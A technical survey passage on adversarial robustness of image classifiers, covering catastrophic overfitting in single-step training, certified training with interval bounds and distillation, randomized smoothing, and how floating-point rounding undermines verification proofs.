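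The failures lie between the original picture and the point that FGSM reaches. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM at sizes other than the 8/255 used in its training. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this pattern "epsilon overfitting". With a fixed step size, training checks only a narrow region around the end of the step, and the loss can rise everywhere else in the box. The earlier example, in which the margin dips below zero at three grey levels and recovers by eight, shows the same pattern.

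The collapse is also fast. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saw validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fall from 45 to 0.5 per cent in one epoch. In a second run with more frequent checkpoints, most of the fall took about 75 batches. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86 per cent during the collapse, so that weaker attack could not be used to detect it.

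### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to start FGSM from a random point and clip the result back into the box, so the training pictures no longer all lie at a fixed distance along one direction. This prevents the collapse at moderate ε. N-FGSM uses stronger noise, typically drawn from a box twice the size, and does not clip the result to the original box. It takes no more compute and prevents the collapse at larger ε, though not at every ε.

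Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss for behaviour that precedes the collapse. GradAlign penalises a network if the gradient at a picture x and the gradient at a random nearby point x + η have different directions:

$$\lambda\big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x,y),\,\nabla_x J(x+\eta,y)\big)\big)$$

If the loss is linear in the box, the two gradients agree everywhere in it and FGSM finds the true maximum. GradAlign is slow because training has to differentiate the gradients themselves. ELLE avoids this by comparing the losses at two random points in the box and a third point on the line between them. It penalises any difference between the loss at the third point and the value that a straight line between the other two losses would give.

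A further group of methods changes the step size during training. SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, uses two gradients that training computes anyway: g at the random start and g′ at the perturbed picture. With p for the sign of g,

$$v = \frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\,\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big)$$

When the loss is linear, g′ equals g, so v is 1 and the limit α\* is at its highest. As the loss starts to curve, both fall. SORA smooths v over many batches and draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and α\*, so the network can't adapt to a single step size. A related measure, the cosine between the two gradients, is also a warning sign. In one FGSM run it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

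Pan and Yao compared the older remedies under the same conditions, running each three times on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The second column of numbers gives the mean accuracy under AutoAttack and its standard deviation.

| Method | Remedy | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | none | 69.17% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 33 |
| FGSM-RS | random start | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 |
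| N-FGSM | larger noise | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 |
| N-AAER | larger noise, penalty on abnormal examples | 77.67% | 47.38 ± 0.18% | 31 |
| GradAlign | aligned gradients | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 |
| ELLE | local linearity | 77.78% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 49 |
| NuAT | similar outputs for clean and perturbed pictures | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 49 |
| LIET | no label information in the attack | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 |
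| PGD with averaged weights | several attack steps | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 |

Plain FGSM may still have collapsed despite its 37.28 per cent, because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on validation pictures. If a network collapses, that checkpoint comes from before the collapse. Stopping early is therefore also a remedy, but it ends training while the network is still inaccurate. The large standard deviation for the random start suggests that it doesn't always work.

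The best single-step methods come within half a point of PGD training with averaged weights, in less than half the time. Without averaged weights, PGD training reached only 44.33 per cent, so comparing against that version would have made the single-step methods look several points better. The order changes on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT fell to 14.41 per cent, compared with 26.64 for LIET and 26.90 for PGD. On TinyImageNet, GradAlign took ten hours, compared with eight for PGD, and was about two points less robust. N-FGSM took only two and a quarter hours and was one point less robust than PGD, so larger noise is the best of these remedies when computation is scarce.

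### Three explanations for the collapse

**Weight drift.** Pan compared the network's weights during the collapse with their moving average, a common training aid in which each new batch counts for 0.0005 of the average. Over 100 batches, the current weights' accuracy under PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while their clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD stayed between 44 and 46 per cent. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its level along the path, but the network lost 69 to 77 per cent of its robustness. On this account, the training loss does not pull the weights back once they start to drift.

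Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A hundred batches make up less than 5 per cent of the moving average, so the average could hardly have collapsed in that time. The training also used label smoothing, which sets the target probability at 0.64 for the correct class and 0.04 for each of the others, so the loss can't fall below about 1.44. At a loss of 1.8, a change of 7.5 per cent would be more than a third of the loss that training can still remove. The longer record is more persuasive. The current weights collapsed in 11 benchmark runs on CIFAR-10. The average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of those runs and never collapsed in the other seven.

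Pan resets the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best. He added this to a new single-step method that collapsed in two of four runs without it. With the reset, none of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45 per cent. The reset was triggered in only one of them. On that run, raising the threshold from eight points to ten delayed the reset by an epoch and lowered the final accuracy from 50.61 per cent to 7.94. Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent, and that the reset can't stop plain FGSM training from collapsing, because the average drifts as well.

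An abnormal adversarial example is a perturbed picture with a lower loss than the original, which means the attack has made the network's task easier. In 2023, Lin and colleagues linked these examples to the start of the collapse. Training on them distorts the boundary between classes a little more, which produces more abnormal examples, and the cycle repeats. Teymourian and colleagues report that most of them appear when the attack uses the same step size as in training. Penalising abnormal examples can prevent the collapse, but it isn't reliable on harder data. Pan lists an average accuracy of 8.74 per cent under AutoAttack for N-AAER on TinyImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points.

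A backdoor is a hidden response planted in a network by adding a pattern, called the trigger, to training pictures. Zhao and colleagues argue that training against FGSM creates one by accident. In their account, the perturbation depends on the correct label, and the network learns to recognise a component shared by all perturbations for one class. This extends the older explanation of label leaking. To test it, they tracked the average FGSM direction for each class and added a term that pushes perturbations away from that average. With the term, the network in the table above didn't collapse and finished with 33.99 per cent accuracy under ten-step PGD and 14.76 per cent under AutoAttack.

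Another of their findings fits less well. In a stable network, the perturbations for different classes formed separate groups, but after the collapse the groups overlapped completely. A trigger that identifies the class should keep the groups apart unless it is too weak to show in that comparison, and Zhao and colleagues do describe it as weak. They also found that further training on clean pictures reverses the collapse only temporarily.

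A remedy's success doesn't prove the explanation behind it, because anything that keeps the loss close to linear around each picture should prevent the collapse. The three accounts may well describe the same event in the weights, in the loss around each picture, and in the features the network uses. None of them yet predicts which training runs will collapse.

### Why PGD-trained networks are hard to certify

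PGD training avoids the collapse but rarely produces a network whose robustness a verifier can prove. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes a seven-layer convolutional network trained with PGD at ε = 2/255. The network had 73.26 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, but a complete verifier, given up to 600 seconds per image, certified 1.2 per cent of the first 500 test images. At 8/255 the figures were 41.62 and 0.0 per cent.

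The reason is that PGD training rewards correct answers at the points the attack visits, however the network arrives at them. It puts no limit on the ranges of values that a verifier has to allow for. Suppose that two hidden units compute the same thing, a = b = ReLU(z), where z can lie anywhere between −r and r, and that the margin is

$$m = 1 + 10a - 10b$$

The margin is always 1, so no attack can succeed. IBP allows a = 0 and b = r at the same time, which gives a bound of 1 − 10r. Linear relaxation puts a line below a and a different line above b. Its best bound is 1 − 5r, which is positive only when r is below 0.2. The unstable ReLUs cause this loss of precision. If z were always positive, both units would equal z, and linear relaxation would give exactly 1.

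Splitting on z would rescue this proof, but it is too slow for a network with thousands of unstable units. The IBP ranges also widen with depth. If δₖ is their width before the activation in layer k and Wᵏ is that layer's weight matrix, then

$$\delta_1 = 2\varepsilon\,|W^1|\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad \delta_k \le |W^k|\,\delta_{k-1}$$

where **1** is a list of ones. The absolute values remove cancellations that the network's real resistance to perturbations may depend on. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) measured the loss at the IBP bounds for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. It was of the order of 10⁵ to 10⁶, whereas random guessing among ten classes gives 2.3. More attack steps in training lowered the figure, because they make the loss more linear, but nowhere near enough for a proof.

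Network size also affects verification. In the sweep by Deshmukh and colleagues, the small PGD-trained networks were easier to verify than IBP-trained ones at most of the sizes tested.

### The IBP loss and the mixed losses

Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the loss. Let m̲ⱼ be the IBP lower bound on f_y − fⱼ over the box. Putting these bounds into the cross-entropy gives

$$L_{\mathrm{IBP}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}\exp(-\underline{m}_j)\Big)$$

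No picture in the box can have a higher loss, since its margins are all at least as large as the bounds. With L_adv for the loss on an attacked picture and L\* for the true maximum,

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} \;\le\; L^* \;\le\; L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

For the two-input network in the earlier examples at ε = 0.4, the FGSM image has a margin of 0.2, the true smallest margin is −0.6, and the IBP lower bound on the margin is −2.2. The corresponding losses are 0.60, 1.04 and 2.31.

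Training on L_IBP alone gives networks that IBP itself can verify quickly, but it costs a great deal of accuracy. A tighter relaxation sounds like the obvious improvement, yet it makes the results worse. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites work that blames discontinuities in the tighter bounds, which make the loss harder to minimise. The best current methods keep IBP and combine it with an attack, using a number α between 0 and 1:

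- MTL-IBP averages the two losses: (1 − α) L_adv + α L_IBP.
- CC-IBP averages the margins first. It computes (1 − α) mⱼ(x_adv) + α m̲ⱼ for each wrong class j and puts the results into the cross-entropy.
- Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the losses: L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α.
- SABR computes the IBP loss on a smaller box of radius αε, which lies inside the original one and contains the attacked picture.

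All four losses equal L_adv at α = 0 and L_IBP at α = 1. In the two-input example with α = 0.1, MTL-IBP gives 0.77, CC-IBP 0.71 and Exp-IBP 0.68. These values are below the true maximum of 1.04, so a mixed loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on it. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

SABR depends more on its attack. In this example, the small box around the FGSM picture contains no failure, and the loss is 0.60, the same as without any bound. With the box around the opposite corner, which a better attack would find, the loss is 1.14.

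These methods also need a careful training schedule, which usually starts with unperturbed images and then raises ε gradually from zero to its target. The networks are shallow, with special initial weights and regularisation to keep the bounds from growing too large.

### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy in 2026

Two papers from 2026 use a PGD-trained network as a teacher for a certifiable one, a technique called distillation. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, teacher and student have the same architecture. The student trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a term that pulls its internal features, the inputs to its last layer, towards the teacher's:

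$$L = L_{\mathrm{CC}} + \beta\sum_i \max\big\{(\underline h_i - t_i)^2,\;(\overline h_i - t_i)^2\big\}$$

Here tᵢ is the teacher's value for feature i on the clean picture. The range from h̲ᵢ to h̄ᵢ mixes the student's value on the attacked picture with the student's IBP bounds, again with weight α. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for the seven-layer network. The certified figures for PGD training cover only the first 500 test images.

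| Training | ε | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (the teacher) | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.38% | 68.25% | 63.54% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 79.87% | 68.71% | 63.21% |
| CC-IBP | 2/255 | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| CC-IBP with distillation | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| PGD (the teacher) | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.34% | 36.03% | 35.16% |
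| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.22% | 36.09% | 35.06% |
| CC-IBP | 8/255 | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| CC-IBP with distillation | 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |

The choice among the three mixed losses barely affects certified accuracy on this network. Certified training nearly closes the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy at 8/255, where the gap is 1.35 points for the distilled network. At 2/255 it is still 6.19 points.

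The teacher has higher accuracy under attack at both perturbation sizes, but that doesn't prove it is more robust. At 8/255, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 41.62 per cent, while the distilled network's is at least about 35 per cent. The teacher is probably more robust, because strong attacks seldom overestimate robust accuracy by enough to reverse the order. The loss of clean accuracy, by contrast, is measured directly.

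Certified accuracy varied little across six runs of the distilled method, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean of ±0.24 points at 2/255 and ±0.50 at 8/255. The large differences between seeds that Le and Cao found on MNIST therefore don't seem to carry over to certified training.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* takes a simpler approach and compares the two networks' output probabilities. Write P_T and P_S for the probabilities that teacher and student assign to the classes, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The loss is

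$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_T(x)\,\|\,P_S(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big) + \alpha L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

The student must give the same answer on the attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one, and the bound does not involve the teacher. In a common setup, this method gave up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching features.

### Certified training as a cure for catastrophic overfitting

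A bound can also protect single-step training from collapse. A collapsed network misclassifies pictures that FGSM never produces, so L_adv is low and L\* is high. L_IBP is at least as high as L\*, so adding some of it to the loss penalises those errors.

De Palma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, which is deeper than the networks usually used in certified training. Plain FGSM training collapsed about halfway through 30 epochs at ε = 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP prevented the collapse at both values of ε once the team had tuned α. ForwAbs, a method the team introduced that needs less computation, also prevented it at both values. ForwAbs runs the recursion for δₖ with equality in place of the inequality and penalises the sum of the final widths, which takes only one extra pass through the network.

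Which formula works depends on the network's depth. In deep networks, the IBP loss can start near 10¹⁴. MTL-IBP then needs a tiny α to keep training stable, which makes the IBP term negligible once the loss falls. With α = 10⁻⁵, an IBP loss of 10¹² adds ten million to the total, while a loss of 100 adds only 0.001. Exp-IBP with α = 0.1 multiplies the total by about 16 at 10¹² and 1.6 at 100, so the IBP loss still affects training when it is small and doesn't swamp the attack loss when it is large. On SVHN, MTL-IBP even seemed more prone to collapse than N-FGSM alone.

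The benefit is clearest for large perturbations, shallow networks and long training. These are accuracies under AutoAttack after 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer network, with the share that IBP certifies in brackets:

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% (0) | 7.13% (0) | 0.23% (0) |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% (0) | 21.13% (0) | 15.14% (0) |
| Exp-IBP with N-FGSM | 38.44% (0) | 20.72% (20.55%) | 14.79% (14.74%) |
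| IBP alone | 29.43% (29.02%) | 21.72% (21.62%) | 16.73% (16.56%) |

At 24/255, IBP training resists AutoAttack better than PGD training does, although it never uses an attack. The IBP network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack differ by at most 0.17 points, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. The result is modest, since always guessing the same class would score 10 per cent, and 24/255 is close to the size at which perturbations can mislead people. At 8/255, PGD training is nearly 11 points ahead of IBP. Exp-IBP did well there only with an α so small that IBP could certify nothing, so preventing the collapse doesn't require a certifiable network.

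On CIFAR-100, the bounds prevented the collapse at 20/255 and above but considerably lowered average robustness at 20/255 and below. With long training at 24/255, IBP reached 3.78 per cent and PGD reached 6.15 per cent. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes. Certified training therefore fixes single-step training at large ε on easy data, but PGD remains the better choice on harder data.

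### Whether the price in clean accuracy is inherent

According to the table of 2026 results, making the seven-layer network certifiable lowers its clean accuracy by 6.6 points at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255, even with distillation. These losses are in addition to any accuracy already lost to PGD training.

The definition of a certificate does not require a network to give up accuracy. How hard a network is to verify depends on both its scores and how it computes them. Neither simple bound can verify the margin 1 + 10a − 10b, but a network that outputs the constant 1 behaves identically and needs no effort to verify. An accurate and robust classifier could in principle have a form that is easy to certify. Only experiments can show whether training can find that form for photographs.

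The evidence at ε = 2/255 suggests that current methods cause much of the accuracy lost in training for certificates. Distillation raised clean accuracy by 1.76 points, accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.59 and certified accuracy by 0.92. All three could not have risen together if the older networks had already reached a fixed limit. The standard competition network at the same ε has even higher clean and certified accuracy. Faster verifiers should help too, because they can handle looser bounds and so allow a smaller α in training.

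There is much less sign of progress at 8/255. Distillation added a point of clean accuracy but did not change certified accuracy, and a better verifier could add little because accuracy under attack is already close to certified accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this perturbation size, but offers no proof. Its main evidence is that networks built to limit how fast their scores can change do better there. If that is right, the 23-point loss comes from certifying this kind of network with this kind of bound, and a different architecture could reduce it.

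## Certificates from random noise

The verifiers described so far follow ranges of values through every layer of a network, so larger networks give looser bounds and longer searches. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier that takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of a picture, and it certifies this new classifier instead of the original network. When Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) published the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. Other methods now compete with it, including certificates that rely on limiting how fast a network's scores can change, which *LipNeXt* (2026) scales up to billion-parameter models.

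### The smoothed classifier

Let f(x) be the label that the original network, the base classifier, gives to a picture x. The noise η adds an independent random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

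Suppose that the most likely label has a probability of at least p, and that p is above ½. Then g gives the same label to every picture whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64. With p = 0.6 the radius is 0.13, and with p = 0.99 it is 1.16. The formula holds for any f, so f can be a network of any size and design.

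### Why the radius holds

An attacker who adds δ to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, so that it centres on x + δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the vote can change. To find that limit, take the base classifier that loses the most votes from the move. It must give the right label to 90 per cent of the original cloud, and those copies should be as rare as possible in the new one. A copy at x + u is more common in the new cloud than in the old one by a factor of

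$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot u}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This factor depends only on how far u reaches in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It gives the right label to everything behind the boundary and a wrong label to everything beyond it. For 90 per cent of the original cloud to lie behind the boundary, its distance from x must be σΦ⁻¹(0.9), or 0.64. After the move, the right label still has a probability of at least

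$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the right label's probability from 0.9 to 0.61 at worst, so that label keeps its majority. At length 0.64 the probability can fall to ½, so the certificate covers only perturbations shorter than that.

The worst case is a linear classifier, and for a two-class linear classifier the certificate is exact. Smoothing does not change any of its labels, and R equals the margin divided by ‖w‖₂. This is the ℓ2 counterpart of the radius at which FGSM succeeds.

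For other networks, R can be far too small. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which the input is a single number, σ is 1, and f gives the wrong label between −0.67 and 0.67 and the right label everywhere else. At x = 0, the right label has a probability of 50.3 per cent, so R is only 0.007. But moving away from 0 in either direction raises that probability, so no perturbation can change the vote.

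### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the vote of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the label's true probability. The bound is too high with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
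4. If p is above ½, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

For the bound p to reach 0.9, a label needs about 90,290 of the 100,000 votes. The same share of 1,000 votes would lower the bound to about 0.87 and the radius from 0.64 to 0.56.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. With n copies, the bound is then α^(1/n), so 100,000 copies give R ≈ 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this limit, but the noise hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues measured this tradeoff with a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet pictures. The columns after the clean accuracy give certified accuracy at five ℓ2 radii.

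| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

### How much of an FGSM box the certificate covers

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an ℓ∞ size of

$$\frac{0.64}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.00165$$

or 0.42 grey levels. The limit of 16 grey levels that Kurakin and colleagues used in most of their ImageNet experiments is 38 times as large. Covering 16 levels would take a radius of 24.3 and therefore a σ of at least 6.4, which means noise several times larger than the whole brightness range.

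In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues converted their own ℓ2 certificates this way. On ImageNet, they certified 38.2 per cent of images at a radius of 1/255, with a clean accuracy of 54.6 per cent.

The conversion loses much less on small images. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2 per cent at 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 86.2 per cent. Both figures are two to three points higher than those of the standard network in the 2026 verification competition. The certified figure is also slightly above Zhang and Sun's calculated limit of 67.49 per cent, which is another reason to doubt that limit. The comparison with the competition network slightly favours smoothing, because the smoothing certificates are probabilistic and Salman and colleagues chose their best classifier from a group that included some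 trained on extra data.

### How the guarantee differs from formal verification

The certificate applies to g, and the base network may remain as easy to fool as before. Anyone who wants the protection has to run the vote on every incoming picture, though this takes fewer copies than certification. With 100 copies per picture, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction on ImageNet, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The predictions were right for 65 per cent of pictures, and the classifier abstained on 12 per cent because the vote was too close. An attacker can often make the classifier abstain by moving a picture almost to the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied.

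A certificate also has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being false with the usual settings. Apart from rounding errors, that chance comes only from the noise drawn during certification. Among 500 pictures, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5.

*LipNeXt* argues that even this makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing the risk requires many more noisy copies. But in the example with 90,290 votes, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius by less than 1 per cent with the same number of copies. The number of copies matters more for large radii, which need an almost unanimous vote.

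Formal verifiers can take exponentially long on a hard picture, while smoothing takes a predictable but long time. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The paper aims to estimate the radius of a new picture with fewer runs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. Its method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, so the guarantee depends on how well the method accounts for the approximation error.

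### Attacking a smoothed classifier

A count of votes gives an attacker no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the picture usually changes no label at all. Salman and colleagues therefore replace each vote with F_y, the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. They draw m noise patterns, average this probability over the noisy copies, and raise the loss

$$L(x') = -\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(x'+\eta_i)\Big)$$

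The steps are those of PGD with an ℓ2 limit. With 20 steps and 128 noise patterns, the attack needs 2,560 gradients per picture.

Cohen and colleagues had earlier tried an attack that averaged the losses of the noisy copies instead of their probabilities, and it was not effective. The two-class case shows why. Averaging the losses weights each copy's gradient by 1 − F_y, so a copy with F_y = 0.01 gets nearly the full weight although its vote is already wrong. Averaging the probabilities first makes the weight proportional to F_y(1 − F_y), which is largest for copies with F_y near 0.5, whose votes are easiest to change.

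With a single noise pattern, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD against the base network. It grew stronger with more patterns, up to about 128.

Salman and colleagues ran this attack on the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues and published the results as curves. Accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of their own, better-trained classifiers, and it can't be below the certified accuracy of the classifiers they attacked, apart from rare false certificates. These two limits give a range at each radius:

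| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 61–73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 43–58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 22–38% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 7–18% |

The gap between attack and certificate is thus at most 16 points at these radii. Some of this gap comes from abstentions. At a radius of 0.5, certification abstained on 15.2 per cent of pictures, and these count as uncertified even if the smoothed classifier labels them correctly.

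Salman and colleagues trained better classifiers by using the same attack to generate training images. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49 to 56 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and from 19 to 28 per cent at 2.0. This kind of adversarial training helps because the certificate depends only on the vote, and not on the wide internal ranges that prevent a verifier from certifying PGD-trained networks.

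### Diffusion denoisers and the best ImageNet results

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. A network trained on clean pictures classifies noisy ones badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. Another solution is to remove the noise before classification. The formula for R still applies if f is the denoiser followed by the classifier.

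Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model learns to generate pictures by recovering training pictures from mixtures of the form √a·x + √(1−a)·noise. Dividing such a mixture by √a leaves the picture plus noise with variance (1−a)/a. The team chose the value of a for which this variance equals σ², scaled the noisy copy to match, and ran the model once. Generating a picture normally takes hundreds of passes, but ordinary classifiers were more accurate on pictures denoised in a single pass, probably because each further pass adds new noise and destroys information about the original.

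Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5 using a public diffusion model and a public classifier, without retraining either. That was 14 percentage points more than any earlier method. At a radius of 3.0 they certified 13.1 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for the best earlier method.

Later work has changed the steps between adding the noise and counting the votes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that using the majority of five votes for each noisy copy, instead of a single vote, raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. For example, if random denoising leads to the right label 90 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 99.1 per cent of the time, and the radius at σ = 0.5 grows from 0.64 to 1.19. If denoising leads to the right label only 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise to a single rival,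 the majority is right just 32 per cent of the time.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on especially harmful denoising errors. When the denoiser estimates the noise wrongly, the error stays in the picture, multiplied by σ, and the classifier receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. The team drew random noise, applied FGSM to it by moving it one step in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient, denoised the result, and used it as a training picture.

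Their certified accuracies are among the highest reported for ImageNet in 2025 or 2026:

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Clean accuracy in the last row is 79 per cent for the classifier used up to a radius of 1.5 and 68 per cent for the one used at larger radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 pictures, so the 74 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points and may not be a real improvement on 71.1. The gains at 1.5 and 3.0 are too large to be sampling error. At 3.0, with σ = 1, a picture is certified only if at most three of its 10,000 noisy copies get a different label.

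## When a proof does not hold on the real machine

Nearly every proof of robustness is about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The running network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. A proof can therefore be mathematically correct while the running network mislabels a picture within ε of the original. A bug in the verifier can also make it report a proof that doesn't exist.

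### How the order of addition changes a sum

The common formats float16, float32 and float64 keep about 3, 7 and 16 decimal digits. Just above 16,777,216, float32 can store only even whole numbers. Take the sum of 1, 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216, which is exactly 2:

- From left to right, float32 gives 2, then 16,777,218, then 2. Every step is exact.
- Starting from 16,777,216, adding 1 gives 16,777,217, which float32 rounds back to 16,777,216. The second 1 disappears in the same way, and the final result is 0.

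In float64, both orders give 2.

Each unit of a network may add up hundreds or thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of pictures the network handles at once, and parallel hardware can change it from one run to the next. The numbers in an ordinary network are much closer in size than those in the example, so changing the order usually changes only the last digits of its scores. But if a margin is close to zero, even that can change the label.

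The verifier's calculations are rounded too. Careful verifiers use interval arithmetic, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the range always contains the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this theoretical soundness. Practical soundness is stricter, because the range must also contain every result that the deployed network can produce. They credit *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) with a similar observation and with the term "implementation gap" for the mismatch.

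In the example, interval arithmetic from left to right has nothing to round and returns the range from 2 to 2. That range is correct for the exact sum, but it misses the 0 that a network gets by adding in the other order. If interval arithmetic starts from the large number, it returns the range from 0 to 4, which contains both results. Extra precision in the verifier doesn't help, because it only bounds the exact sum more tightly.

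Szász and colleagues prove that if the machine may add numbers in any order, a verifier that follows only one order can miss a possible result. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find the lowest result, and the team suspects finding it is NP-hard.

### False certificates on ordinary networks

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for pictures whose label changes within a radius a certifier had declared safe. Even for a linear classifier, where the ℓ2 radius has an exact formula, the computed value can be slightly too large. Their attack moves a picture towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring perturbations that differ only in the last digits.

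The experiment tested the attack on 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of MNIST digits, and used two counts of its successes. The loose count measures the length of each perturbation with ordinary floating-point software, which may understate it. The strict count includes a perturbation only if a guaranteed upper limit on its true length is within the certified radius. By the loose count, the attack worked against 44 classifiers, on up to 23.24 per cent of the test images. By the strict count, it worked against 11, on at most 0.16 per cent.

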